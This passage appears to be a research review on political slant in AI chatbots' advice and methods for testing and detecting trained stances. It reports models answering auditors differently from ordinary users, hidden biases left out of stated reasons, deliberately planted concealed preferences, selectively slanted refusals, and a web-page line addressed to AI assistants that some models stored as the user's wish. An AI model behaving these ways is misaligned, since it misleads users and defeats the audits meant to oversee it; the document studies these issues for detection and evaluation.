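On every issue where the Communists took a left-wing position, at least one other party, usually the Social Democrats, took the same one, so the Communists weren't the only match for these voters. GPT-5 Mini also recommended the Communists to most of the voters who wanted cooperation with China, even though the party had said in a newspaper's survey that it neither favoured nor opposed closer ties, while the Social Democrats were in favour.

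Asking a model to name a single party probably makes its lean look stronger than it is. A model that rates three parties almost equally but always names its first choice gives the same answers as one that rates that party far above the others.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the shift towards the Communist Party to the web pages available to the models. The party puts its newspaper online for free, while major Japanese newspapers block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. Party websites, mainly the Communists', were the leading source for 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers. Web search can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers repeated the test in March with search switched off, left-wing opinions still pushed all four models they tried towards the Communists, although the effect was much weaker in two of them.

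They also tested four newer models. With web search, a left-wing opinion in the prompt raised the Communist share by 39 to 60 points, averaged over the twelve issues. Without search, the increase was about the same for GPT-5.4 (60 points, against 56 with search), Grok 4.20 (40 against 46) and Claude Opus 4.6 (42 against 43). Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96 of 100 requests when it couldn't search. The sizes are rough, because the baseline for each model and condition was only four prompts without an opinion. Even so, the lean in three of the newer models doesn't depend on web search. The party's free pages may have been in their training data. Models from several companies share the lean, so one company's fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause.

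The neutrality norm affected which voters got an answer. GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of voters who gave no opinion, but only 16% of those with left-wing opinions and 21% of those with right-wing ones. It refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every voter who gave no opinion and none who gave one.

Whether a model recommends a vote also depends on how it is asked. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, published in his newsletter Free Systems, Hall describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in an American congressional election. It declined to recommend anyone, gave facts about the election and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. The same model never refused in the Japanese test, where the prompt told it to write only a party's name on the first line.

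### German and Dutch voters

In Germany, the tilt was in the opposite direction. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party to each of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 election, based on their answers. They gave the model each voter's positions on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and the voter's rating of each issue's importance, from 1 to 5. They left out age, education and the usual signs of party loyalty.

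They compared its picks with those of a simple formula, similar to the ones that voting-advice websites use:

match = −Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

A three-point disagreement lowers the match score by 15 on an issue of importance 5 and by 3 on an issue of importance 1. The party positions came from a survey of political scientists. The formula recommends the party with the highest score.

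Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. For just over half, its choice was a closer match than the party they had voted for, so most of its advice was reasonable on these three issues. But it recommended the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to about 20%. Gemini recommended the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with the formula's 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with the centre-right Christian Democrats or the free-market FDP. When Gemini and the formula differed, Gemini usually picked another party on the same side of politics.

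This may come from a factual error rather than a political preference. If Gemini rates the Christian Democrats as softer on immigration than they are, it will wrongly send voters who want strict immigration rules to the AfD, just as it would if it preferred the AfD. The test also differed from a chat, because Gemini filled in files of about 20 voters at a time.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established voting-advice websites and found that the chatbots recommended an even narrower range of parties. According to its *AP warns* (2025), their first choice was either the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% and 25%. The University of Amsterdam (2025)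 adds that some parties almost never appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

In all three countries, the voter's opinions mostly determined which political side the models recommended, but something else determined which party on that side. This other factor doesn't consistently favor the left or the right, since a general left-wing lean could help explain the Japanese result but not the German one. Models may recommend a party too often when their training data contains a lot of text about it, as Atkinson and Saproza suggest for the AfD. If so, training a model to support a carbon tax could affect which party it recommends less than the amount of text about each party does.

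### What a chatbot remembers about the voter

Unlike invented voters, many real users have months of past conversations that ChatGPT can draw on. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, a Princeton group had 160 people in five states ask ChatGPT political questions through their own accounts. They asked each question four times, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Two models from different companies then rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

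*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports preliminary results on how memory affects ChatGPT's answers. Because answers to the same question always vary a little, the group compared the gap between an answer with memory and one without it to the gap between two answers without memory. The first gap was about 0.1 points larger on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations.

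These averages are small, but some individual answers shifted more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Otherwise, the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the group found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

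Adaptation of this kind moves Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, whereas a trained stance would move both the same way, so the adaptation largely cancels out in an average over a balanced group. Comparing answers with memory on and off measures the adaptation. The answers with memory off are closer to the model's own lean, but they don't isolate it completely because ChatGPT often still has access to a user's name and rough location.

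### Policy recommendations and who coded them

Released models do lean the same way when asked to recommend policies rather than parties. Besides the two deliberately partisan models described earlier, Rozado audited 20 ordinary chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. gpt-4o-mini labeled most of each chatbot's recommendations as left-leaning. The requests didn't describe a user with goals of their own, so the results reflect the models' defaults.

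The choice of coder matters more here than it did for the partisan pair, which scored on opposite sides of the centre. If all 20 chatbots score on the same side, a misplaced centre could produce much of the result. The coder is also a smaller model related to GPT-4o, which was the fourth most biased of the 20 in Rozado's combined ranking. If the coder shared GPT-4o's lean, it might well label left-leaning proposals as centrist, and the true tilt would be larger than the measured one.

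Rozado's count of partisan phrases requires no such coder, and its results agree. Every chatbot's text was closer to the speech of Democrats in Congress than to that of Republicans. When Rozado applied the count to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of those outlets' bias. The count therefore does detect slant, although the doubt about everyday English still applies.

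Rozado also tested base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't had the training that turns them into assistants. Their recommendations leaned left too, but less strongly. They scored near the centre on political orientation tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the lean in the recommendations. Rozado suspects that the base models' often incoherent answers made the test results less clear. The same incoherence could make their recommendations look less left-leaning than they are.

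The comparison between base models and chatbots is the closest any of these audits comes to testing models before and after assistant training. It suggests that this training strengthened the lean, but the training has many parts, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one part. The models are also about two years old.

### Uneven treatment without an opinion

Newer models may give fewer verdicts but still treat the left and the right differently. To test for covert political bias, Phan and colleagues chose 50 pairs of subjects that play similar roles on the left and the right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and the right to bear arms. They asked each model to write both positively and negatively about each subject. One pair was Christianity and Islam. When asked to criticise Christianity, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms and blamed them on the religion itself.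 It refused to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and instead offered a more limited critique that distinguished the religion from extremists and from ordinary believers.

A judge model then scored the answers for even-handed rhetoric and helpfulness. To score rhetoric, it read both answers together and looked for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, choosing extreme examples or demanding more proof from one side. To score helpfulness, it read each answer alone and checked whether the model had properly engaged with the request.

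| Model | Even rhetoric | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B before consistency training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Phan and colleagues call the second measure "Helpfulness Consistency", but it averages helpfulness and does not compare the two sides. A model that refused every request would treat left and right identically but score zero. A middling score could mean the model partly helped both sides, or helped one fully and the other not at all. The measure is meant to stop a model from earning a high score for even rhetoric by hedging everything.

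The training used about 1,000 prompts. For half of them, a judge compared the model's answer with one deliberately left-wing text and one right-wing text on the same subject, and the reward was highest for an answer midway between them. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that avoided the question received little reward. For the other half, they rewarded helpfulness alone. The training removed about half of the gap between Qwen's original score and perfectly even rhetoric. On a separate test, which counts how often a model either helps both sides or declines both, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%. But if one side's texts were more extreme than the other's, the model will have learned the wrong midpoint.

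The rewards applied only to written answers, but as a side effect, Qwen's choices between pairs of policy proposals also became more centrist, and its forced choices gave more equal weight to the lives of different racial groups. This is relevant to survey training, although survey training would have to work in the opposite direction, from choices to writing. If training on one can change the other, the two probably have something in common inside this model, as in the shared-valuation account.

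Instructions were less effective than training. Giving Claude the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic publishes made its rhetoric more even but reduced its helpfulness by about as much.

### Everyday choices

Far more people ask about jobs and friends than about political parties. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, more than half of them from a forum for women. They used GPT-4o to label the value behind each option. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, the values were fulfilment and stability. The researchers grouped 2,288 labels into four broad values: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

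GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had to pick one option per dilemma and give no explanation. The score for a value is its average rate of wins against the other three:

winning rate = (wins against second value + wins against third + wins against fourth) ÷ 3

Each term is the share of dilemmas between two values in which the model chose the first. If a model chose growth over security in 55% of such dilemmas, over achievement in 60% and over connection in 65% (invented figures), growth's winning rate would be 0.60. In the actual results, all three models favoured growth over connection on all four forums. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the models weren't just picking the first option.

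The posts are full of details about what the writers want, so it is hard to tell how much of this pattern comes from the models' own leanings. Someone who asks strangers whether to end a friendship may already have good reasons to end it, and a model that takes those reasons into account will often choose growth over connection. A researcher could separate the two influences by rewriting the same dilemma so that the reasons on each side are equally strong.

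Chen and colleagues forced a choice, but in ordinary use a model can explain the trade-off and let the user decide. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) measured how often five models named an option without giving the trade-off in 20 everyday choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. They did this in 0 to 3% of answers when the model's memory held only facts about the user. Adding a note that the user "prefers short, simple answers" raised the rate to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other three models ranged from 3% to 15%.

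In another condition, the user never asked for brevity but had earlier asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. DeepSeek and Gemini always saved that line as the user's own wish for very short answers without warnings. Later, DeepSeek named an option without mentioning the trade-off in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never did.

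This adaptation goes too far, since someone who wants a short answer hasn't asked the model to decide. In the toy formula, the stored note lowers the score of "no verdict". Cahyono didn't count which options the models chose, so the study doesn't show a lean, but it does show that a lean would matter most in short replies that pick an option. One of Gemini's short replies told a parent travelling to Edinburgh with two young children to take the train, partly because it was "better for your carbon footprint". A stance on climate policy could easily go unnoticed in a reply like that, because the reply doesn't include the case for flying.

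Cahyono tested a procedure in which the models first listed what any user must know, without seeing the user's profile, and then wrote the answer. With a memory describing the user as anxious and fond of brevity, and a request to keep things simple, this procedure cut the share of bare picks from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 35% to 5% for Gemini.

### Posts chosen for a feed

A model can also steer people by choosing what they read. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the best 10 of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit, over 5,400 rounds in total. The models saw only the text of each post, without names or like counts, and had no information about who would read the feed, so they could not adapt their choices to a user.

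All three models strongly favoured posts on divisive subjects, even when the instruction was only "Rank these posts". On X, where the researchers could estimate authors' politics from their profiles, 43% of the posts on offer came from right-leaning authors and 18% from left-leaning ones. The models picked left-leaning authors more often than their share would predict. This effect was small, about a quarter as large as the preference for divisive posts, but it appeared with all three companies' models.

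The models weren't shown who had written a post, so they must have been responding to something in the text. It could be the opinion itself. It could also be the subject, because the models favored posts about news and social issues over posts about daily life, and left-leaning authors may write more of the former. A company that wanted to remove the political tilt would need to know which it was. Rewording the instruction is unlikely to be enough, because across six instructions, from "informative" to "controversial", the tilt varied only a quarter as much as the preference for longer words.

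## How to test advice for a trained stance

Unlike an auditor of released models, a researcher who trains a model can trace the cause of a slant in its advice, because the researcher decides what each copy learns. An experiment on the carbon tax would start with one open model and a few hundred survey questions on climate policy.

### Copies of one model

Two of the copies are opposed models, one trained on the answer that favours climate policy for every training question and the other on the opposite answer. A third copy, the control, trains for the same number of steps on an equal number of survey questions in the same format, but about unrelated subjects such as television and sport. The original model also takes all the tests.

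The recommendation shift is then the difference between the opposed models on the same requests:

shift = (pro-tax copy's rate) − (anti-tax copy's rate)

Invented figures for the car buyer show why the control is worth the trouble.

| Copy | Recommends the electric car |
|---|---|
| Original model | 45% |
| Control | 52% |
| Pro-tax | 58% |
| Anti-tax | 47% |

The pro-tax and anti-tax copies differ by 11 percentage points. Survey training on any subject raised the rate by 7 points, and the stance then moved it up another 6 points in the pro-tax copy and down 5 in the anti-tax copy. Someone who compared the copies only with the original model would wrongly attribute 13 points to the pro-tax training and conclude that the anti-tax training had also pushed the model towards electric cars.

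Fine-tuning can change behavior that the training data doesn't cover. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method for measuring how fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as its readiness to refuse harmful requests. Its author, Jerry Kaplan, trained two small models on 6,000 medical questions with correct, harmless answers. None of this data concerned refusals, yet the share of harmful requests refused fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B answering without step-by-step reasoning. These figures are rough because the test had only 35 harmful requests. Because of this side effect, Kaplan compared models trained on harmful medical advice with the copies trained on correct advice, not with the original models.

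Before testing any advice, the researcher should put new climate questions to the opposed models in survey form. If the models don't give opposite answers, the training has failed, and a lack of difference in their advice wouldn't show whether trained opinions carry over. The researcher could also usefully train one set of models on answer letters and another on the full text of the answers, since the everyday-values experiment used full text and Jo used letters.

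### Requests that leave room for a stance

Each copy of the model writes essays about the carbon tax and gives advice on decisions related to it. Some essay prompts should ask for balance and some should not, because a developer checking the model might do either. The requests for advice should become progressively less related to the survey questions, going from a councillor considering a local carbon charge, to a voter choosing between two candidates, to a buyer choosing between two cars. If the shift shrinks as the requests become less related, the researcher learns how far the stance extends beyond the survey questions.

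The users' needs should favour neither option, because a stance changes few recommendations when one option plainly suits the user better. Guessing which users meet this condition is unreliable, so the researcher can test user profiles on the control copy and keep those for which it recommends each option about half the time.

Some models give almost the same answer every time, even to questions that divide people evenly, so few profiles get mixed answers from them. For those models, changing one detail in small steps works better. The electric car might cost £500 more than the petrol car in one request, £1,000 more in the next, and so on. If the pro-tax copy switches to recommending the petrol car at a premium of £4,000 and the anti-tax copy switches at £2,500, the pro-tax copy would have the buyer pay up to £1,500 more for the electric car. Most readers will find that easier to judge than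 a difference in percentages.

For the voter's request, matched prompts swap the candidates' positions on the tax and keep their names, records and bus policies the same. Also listing the candidates in both orders gives four versions of every request. If a copy tends to pick the first name listed, or a particular name, that tendency will then favor each side of the tax issue equally often.

The wording of a prompt can itself be slanted. Many studies build prompts from templates, inserting a subject into a phrase such as "give me a description of". In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) sent GPT 5.4 mini 2,700 templated prompts and 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real users. Three judge models scored the replies from −2 to +2, with urgency about climate change at the negative end. When the user asked for information and took no side, the replies averaged −1.63 for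 templated prompts and −0.39 for realistic ones. The template used the phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which GPT seems to have interpreted as a claim that the problem is severe.

Across all 18 combinations of subject and task in which the user took no side, replies averaged 0.48 points from neutral for templated prompts and 0.07 points for realistic ones. A loaded phrase would affect the pro-tax and anti-tax copies alike, so it wouldn't create a difference between them. But it could push both copies so far towards one end of the scale that it hides the effect of the trained stance. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separates three ways a prompt can do this: contested terms, built-in premises and details about the user. A researcher could check the carbon-tax prompts for each.

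### Scoring the answers

The judges must not know which copy wrote an answer. For advice, they should record whether the copy recommended the electric car, the petrol car or neither. For essays, they should grade the lean of the whole text, because counting verdicts would miss almost all of the stance's effect. In the earlier toy formula, a stance that changed the advice to ten in a hundred balanced buyers changed the verdict in only about one essay in a thousand.

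Language models can do most of the judging, with people checking a sample. Chalkidis used three models as judges, from developers in China, Europe and the United States, and took the majority label. None of those developers had made a model under test, which reduces the risk that a judge shares the tested model's leanings.

A judge needn't be perfect. As Kaplan argues, if it makes the same mistakes about both copies, they cancel when the researcher subtracts one rate from the other. Random mistakes instead make the shift look smaller. If a judge mislabels one recommendation in ten at random, a true shift of 10 points will appear as 8. That is tolerable when the shift is obvious, but it matters when the researcher wants to claim that there is no shift.

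Researchers can also check the test by planting a slant of known size. For example, they could tell the control copy to favour the electric car in a random tenth of the requests. If the copy normally recommends that car half the time and follows the instruction every time, its overall rate should rise by 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%. A test that can't detect this rise would also miss a trained slant of the same size.

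### Showing that the essays are neutral

People would worry if training shifted a model's advice but left its essays unchanged. A significance test can support the claim that the advice shifted, but not the claim that the essays stayed the same, because a test on too few essays can miss a real difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with a similar problem in models shrunk to reduce running costs, commits in advance not to "interpret failure to reject a difference as equivalence".

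In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the copies differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The researcher first declares a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and then runs two one-sided tests to see whether the data rule out a difference beyond the margin in each direction. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the copies are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

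Suppose judges score each essay from −2 (completely against the tax) to +2 (completely for it), and the scores of individual essays have a standard deviation of 0.6. The pro-tax copy's essays score 0.03 higher on average than the anti-tax copy's, and the margin is 0.1.

| Essays per copy | 90% interval for the difference | Significant difference? | Equivalent within ±0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.17 to 0.23 | No | Not shown |
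| 500 | −0.03 to 0.09 | No | Yes |

The significance test gives the same result in both rows, although with 50 essays the lean could still be more than twice the margin. A careless team that relied only on significance tests could produce an alarming result by collecting thousands of pieces of advice but only 20 essays. That much advice could reveal even a small shift, while 20 essays could easily show "no significant difference" even if they had shifted too.

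*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a reanalysis of a test for sycophancy (the tendency of models to agree with users), includes both an unresolved result and a confirmed null. The unresolved comparison gave a difference of 7.8 points, but the data could only place the effect within 15.2 points of zero. The confirmed null gave a difference of 0.7 points, and the data placed the effect within 4.5 points of zero.

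The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, yet all 12 models that could be compared passed as equivalent, because the margin was 10 points and those four gaps were at most 4.8. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for puzzles, but for advice it would count most of the shifts worth looking for as equivalent. One way to set a margin for essays is to show people pairs of essays with known leans and choose a margin below the smallest lean they notice. Another is to report the tightest margin the data can support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does, and let readers decide whether it is tight enough. In the table above, that margin would be 0.23 for 50 essays and 0.09 for 500.

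A finding that the advice did not shift should come with an upper bound on the size of any shift, and that bound should allow for the judges' random mistakes.

### How many answers, and how many training runs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of answers needed from each model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' true rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level.

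| Rates to tell apart | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 65% | about 170 |
| 50% and 60% | about 390 |
| 50% and 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

Testing with balanced users is more practical because it takes fewer answers. In the earlier toy formula, detecting the stance takes about 390 answers per model with balanced buyers and about 2,600 with buyers who already want low emissions.

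These numbers assume that the answers are independent, which is rarely true. If a researcher writes six versions of one request, a copy that favours the electric car in the first will probably favour it in the other five. Kaplan wrote 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and found that similar answers to paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With three times the variance, a test that needed 1,560 answers would need almost 4,700. Adding scenarios helps much more than adding paraphrases, and the analysis should treat each scenario as one unit.

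Answers from one training run also resemble each other, which is a more serious problem because asking more questions doesn't solve it. Training begins from a random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the new weights and the order of the examples. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same questions. They had already spent weeks interpreting smaller differences between their training methods. They calculated that reliably detecting an effect of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each method, and an effect of 3.2 points about 40.

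That estimate rests on three runs, one of which went badly, and it concerns accuracy rather than advice. Other evidence on how much runs vary is mixed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model trained on the same ordinary data could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed within their margins of error. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that few studies compare seeds, because every run costs money.

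The two sources of noise combine as follows, for R training runs on each side and n answers from each run:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √[2 × (s²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × n))]

The term s is the standard deviation between runs, and p is the rate of recommending the option. Suppose s is 2 points and p is 50%.

| Runs per side | Answers per run | Smallest detectable shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 9.1 points |
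| 1 | 100,000 | 7.9 points |
| 10 | 200 | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |

Spreading 2,000 answers over ten runs is far better than taking 100,000 from one. Detecting a two-point shift would take about 25 runs per side, even with 1,000 answers from each run. The formula is slightly optimistic with only a few runs, and a researcher couldn't estimate s from a single run per side. A pilot with three or four control runs would give a first estimate.

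Kaplan adds a simple check that any such study could copy. Every model answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two sets of answers was zero. On one group of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, which is what chance predicts. But readings of the same model varied by up to about 3 points between rented servers. The opposed models should therefore run side by side on one machine, or a difference between servers could be mistaken for a stance.

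### Models that adapt to the tester

A model may answer a researcher differently than it answers a customer. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to three sets of political questions. With no information about the person asking, all six leaned left. On the 500 Pew questions that divided the parties most, their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70–77% of the time.

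The researchers then added one sentence in which the user, "as a conservative Republican", asked for the model's view. The share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The same sentence from a progressive Democrat raised the share by much less, to 85–93%.

Part of that asymmetry comes from starting near the top of the scale. Törnberg and Schimmel propose another reason, which is that models already assume a bare survey question comes from someone on the left. When they asked the models to describe the person asking, 94% of the descriptions were of a researcher, a pollster or someone similar. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models gave the Democratic answer 75% of the time if they had no information about the user, 87% for the progressive and 19% for the conservative.

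The phrase "as a conservative Republican" could work as an instruction to answer like one. The models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right, which Törnberg and Schimmel take as a sign that the models adapt to the user. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured each move from the model's own starting point, and a model that starts further left has to move further to reach the same position. The question about what the asker wants to hear is better evidence, though a model's account of its reasons may not match what drives its answers.

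A test that uses only one kind of asker can mislead. The risk is limited when comparing the advice of models trained toward opposing stances, because both copies receive the same prompts and any tilt they share cancels out. The risk is greater for the essays, because two copies might write equally neutral essays for someone who sounds like a researcher but quite different ones for a user who complains about petrol prices. The researcher should therefore collect both essays and advice using several askers, including some who state a party, and check whether the essays are equivalent for each asker separately.

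### Slanted refusals

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) treats refusals as results, whereas many studies drop them or count them as neutral. In 7,500 conversations with six systems, scripted users revealed their views in small talk, asked a question, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. If refusals counted as the midpoint, its average position would look neutral for every group, so the difference is visible only in the refusal rates. All six systems readily took the user's side on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they could adapt to users and held back only on some subjects.

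Refusals alone can slant advice. Suppose the pro-tax candidate suits the voter better in 100 requests, and the anti-tax candidate does in another 100. A copy answers 80 requests from the first group and 40 from the second, and always names the better match. None of its advice is bad, but it recommends the pro-tax candidate twice as often. Slama and colleagues found selective refusals like this in donation advice. The rates in the shift should therefore use all requests as the denominator and count "neither" as a separate outcome.

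When refusals are common, the researcher should also calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose each copy refuses to advise 100 of 1,000 car buyers. Among the other 900, the pro-tax copy recommends the electric car 60% of the time and the anti-tax copy 50%, a shift of 10 points. If the pro-tax copy would have recommended the petrol car in all 100 refusals and the anti-tax copy the electric one, the shift across all 1,000 buyers would be −1 point. If those recommendations were swapped, it would be 19 points.

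Timoneda ran a similar worst-case check on how far each system's position on abortion moved towards the user's. The result held for GPT-5.5, which refused 7% of the time. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused 76% of the time, the bounds ranged from strong movement away from the user's position to strong movement towards it.

### With and without reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can hide the effects of training. Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, a fraction of which was subtly harmful, then asked them questions such as whether they would take on more resources than a task needed. With reasoning turned off, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the control. Allowing even 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, removed most of that difference, and with reasoning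 fully on the two gave acceptable answers almost exactly as often.

The training examples contained no reasoning, so one explanation is that they mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers without reasoning first. Survey-answer fine-tuning also uses examples without reasoning, so a trained stance might appear only when reasoning is off, and companies often turn it off to save money. The test should therefore include both essays and advice, each with reasoning on and off.

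### Looking for a stance nobody has disclosed

In the tests described so far, the researcher knows which stance to look for. A company that buys a model from a supplier doesn't know this, and it can't write matched prompts for every subject on which the model might have a stance.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* describes an automated search for details that change a tested model's decisions without appearing among the reasons it gives. The system first shows a language model 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and asks which details might sway a decision. It then gives the tested model many pairs of inputs that differ only in one suggested detail. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved applicants who belonged to a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than others with identical finances. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

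The statistics use only the pairs in which the decision flips. If b pairs flip one way and c the other, McNemar's test computes

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a search of this kind adds a "low emissions" label to one of two similar products in 1,000 requests for advice. The recommendation switches to the labelled product in 60 pairs and away from it in 30. This gives a test statistic of 10, which chance would produce less than twice in 1,000 tries. That would be convincing if the label were the only idea tested. But if the search has tried 100 ideas and none of them matters, there is about a 15% chance that at least one will produce a result this strong by luck. The system therefore divides the 5% significance level by the number of ideas, which lowers the threshold to 1 in 2,000, and the label's result fails. With twice as many pairs and the same split, the statistic would be 20, which passes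 easily.

To test the system, its makers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The search caught 34 of 40 such cases. However, it can only find details that the guessing model proposes, and all the main tests involved yes-or-no decisions. The makers suggest that it could handle open-ended recommendations if another measure replaced the yes or no. A judge's record of which option the model recommended would work. The search also can't tell a trained stance from a lean the model already had, but a buyer with access to the original model could run the search on both and look for details that affect the new model's decisions more.

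In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) describe a way to find a hidden preference without first guessing its subject. The method needs the suspect model, the original model it came from, and the probabilities both give to each next token. The researchers reason that a hidden preference leaves small traces in those probabilities even when the text looks ordinary. They therefore attach a very small add-on, equivalent to 16 extra tokens before every prompt, to the original model and train the add-on to make that model imitate the suspect on 5,000 unrelated prompts. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it learns the strongest consistent one, which is often the preference, and drops the many weaker ones that hid it. The imitation then shows the preference much more openly than the suspect did.

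An automated auditor questioned two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one given a preference for owls and the other for the soft drink Fanta. It questioned each model in 30 separate sessions without knowing what to look for. The table shows how often it identified the preference.

| Model and preference | Suspect model | Small imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, owls | 37% | 70% |
| Llama, Fanta | 33% | 100% |
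| Qwen3-4B, owls | 12% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, Fanta | 8% | 47% |

Larger imitations did worse because they had enough capacity to copy the concealment too. The method also worked in 28 of 30 sessions after the owl model had further training in mathematics.

A stance on climate policy would be harder to detect than a taste for owls. A taste for owls makes a few words more likely, whereas a political stance may slightly change the probability of many words. Talaei and colleagues list political framing among the cases they haven't tested. They also planted the preferences by training the model to imitate a copy that had an instruction in its prompt. Their add-on works much like a prompt instruction, which probably helps it recover preferences planted this way, but fine-tuning on survey answers involves no hidden instruction. A company that can access the suspect model only through a chat window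 can't use the method.

### How often an alarm is right

A detector's success with models that have a planted bias says nothing about how it treats clean ones, and most models a company screens may well be clean. Suppose 1% of models are slanted, and a detector catches 90% of slanted models but also flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 models:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
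| Slanted | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not slanted | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are correct, or about 15%. If 10% of models were slanted, about two-thirds of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows what share of models have a trained stance, so the detection rate alone isn't enough to judge how much to trust an alarm.

Repeating a test makes false alarms more likely if one positive result is enough to flag a model. If each session with an auditor has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 30 independent sessions will flag about 79% of clean models. Talaei and colleagues avoid this by reporting the share of sessions that succeed. Readings of a model's internal activations can also cause false alarms. In Kaplan's experiment, training Qwen on correct medical advice moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful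 content added afterward did, so a detector that reacted to any large movement would have flagged a harmless model.

A second, independent test removes most of the false alarms. If all 585 flagged models go through another detector with the same error rates, it will flag 81 of the slanted models and about 25 of the others, so roughly three in four of the models flagged twice will be slanted. The two tests have to fail for different reasons, so running the same prompts again wouldn't count. When the first test identifies a subject, the best second test is the one for a known stance, which puts new matched requests on that subject to both the flagged model and the original it came from.

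## What slanted advice does to the people who receive it

Comparing models trained to hold opposing opinions can show that training has slanted their advice, but it takes experiments on people to show whether the slant changes what anyone thinks or does. No such experiment appears to have used a model that was trained to hold a stance through survey answers. The closest ones use models that researchers told to take a side, or ordinary models with whatever lean they already had.

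### Talking to a partisan model

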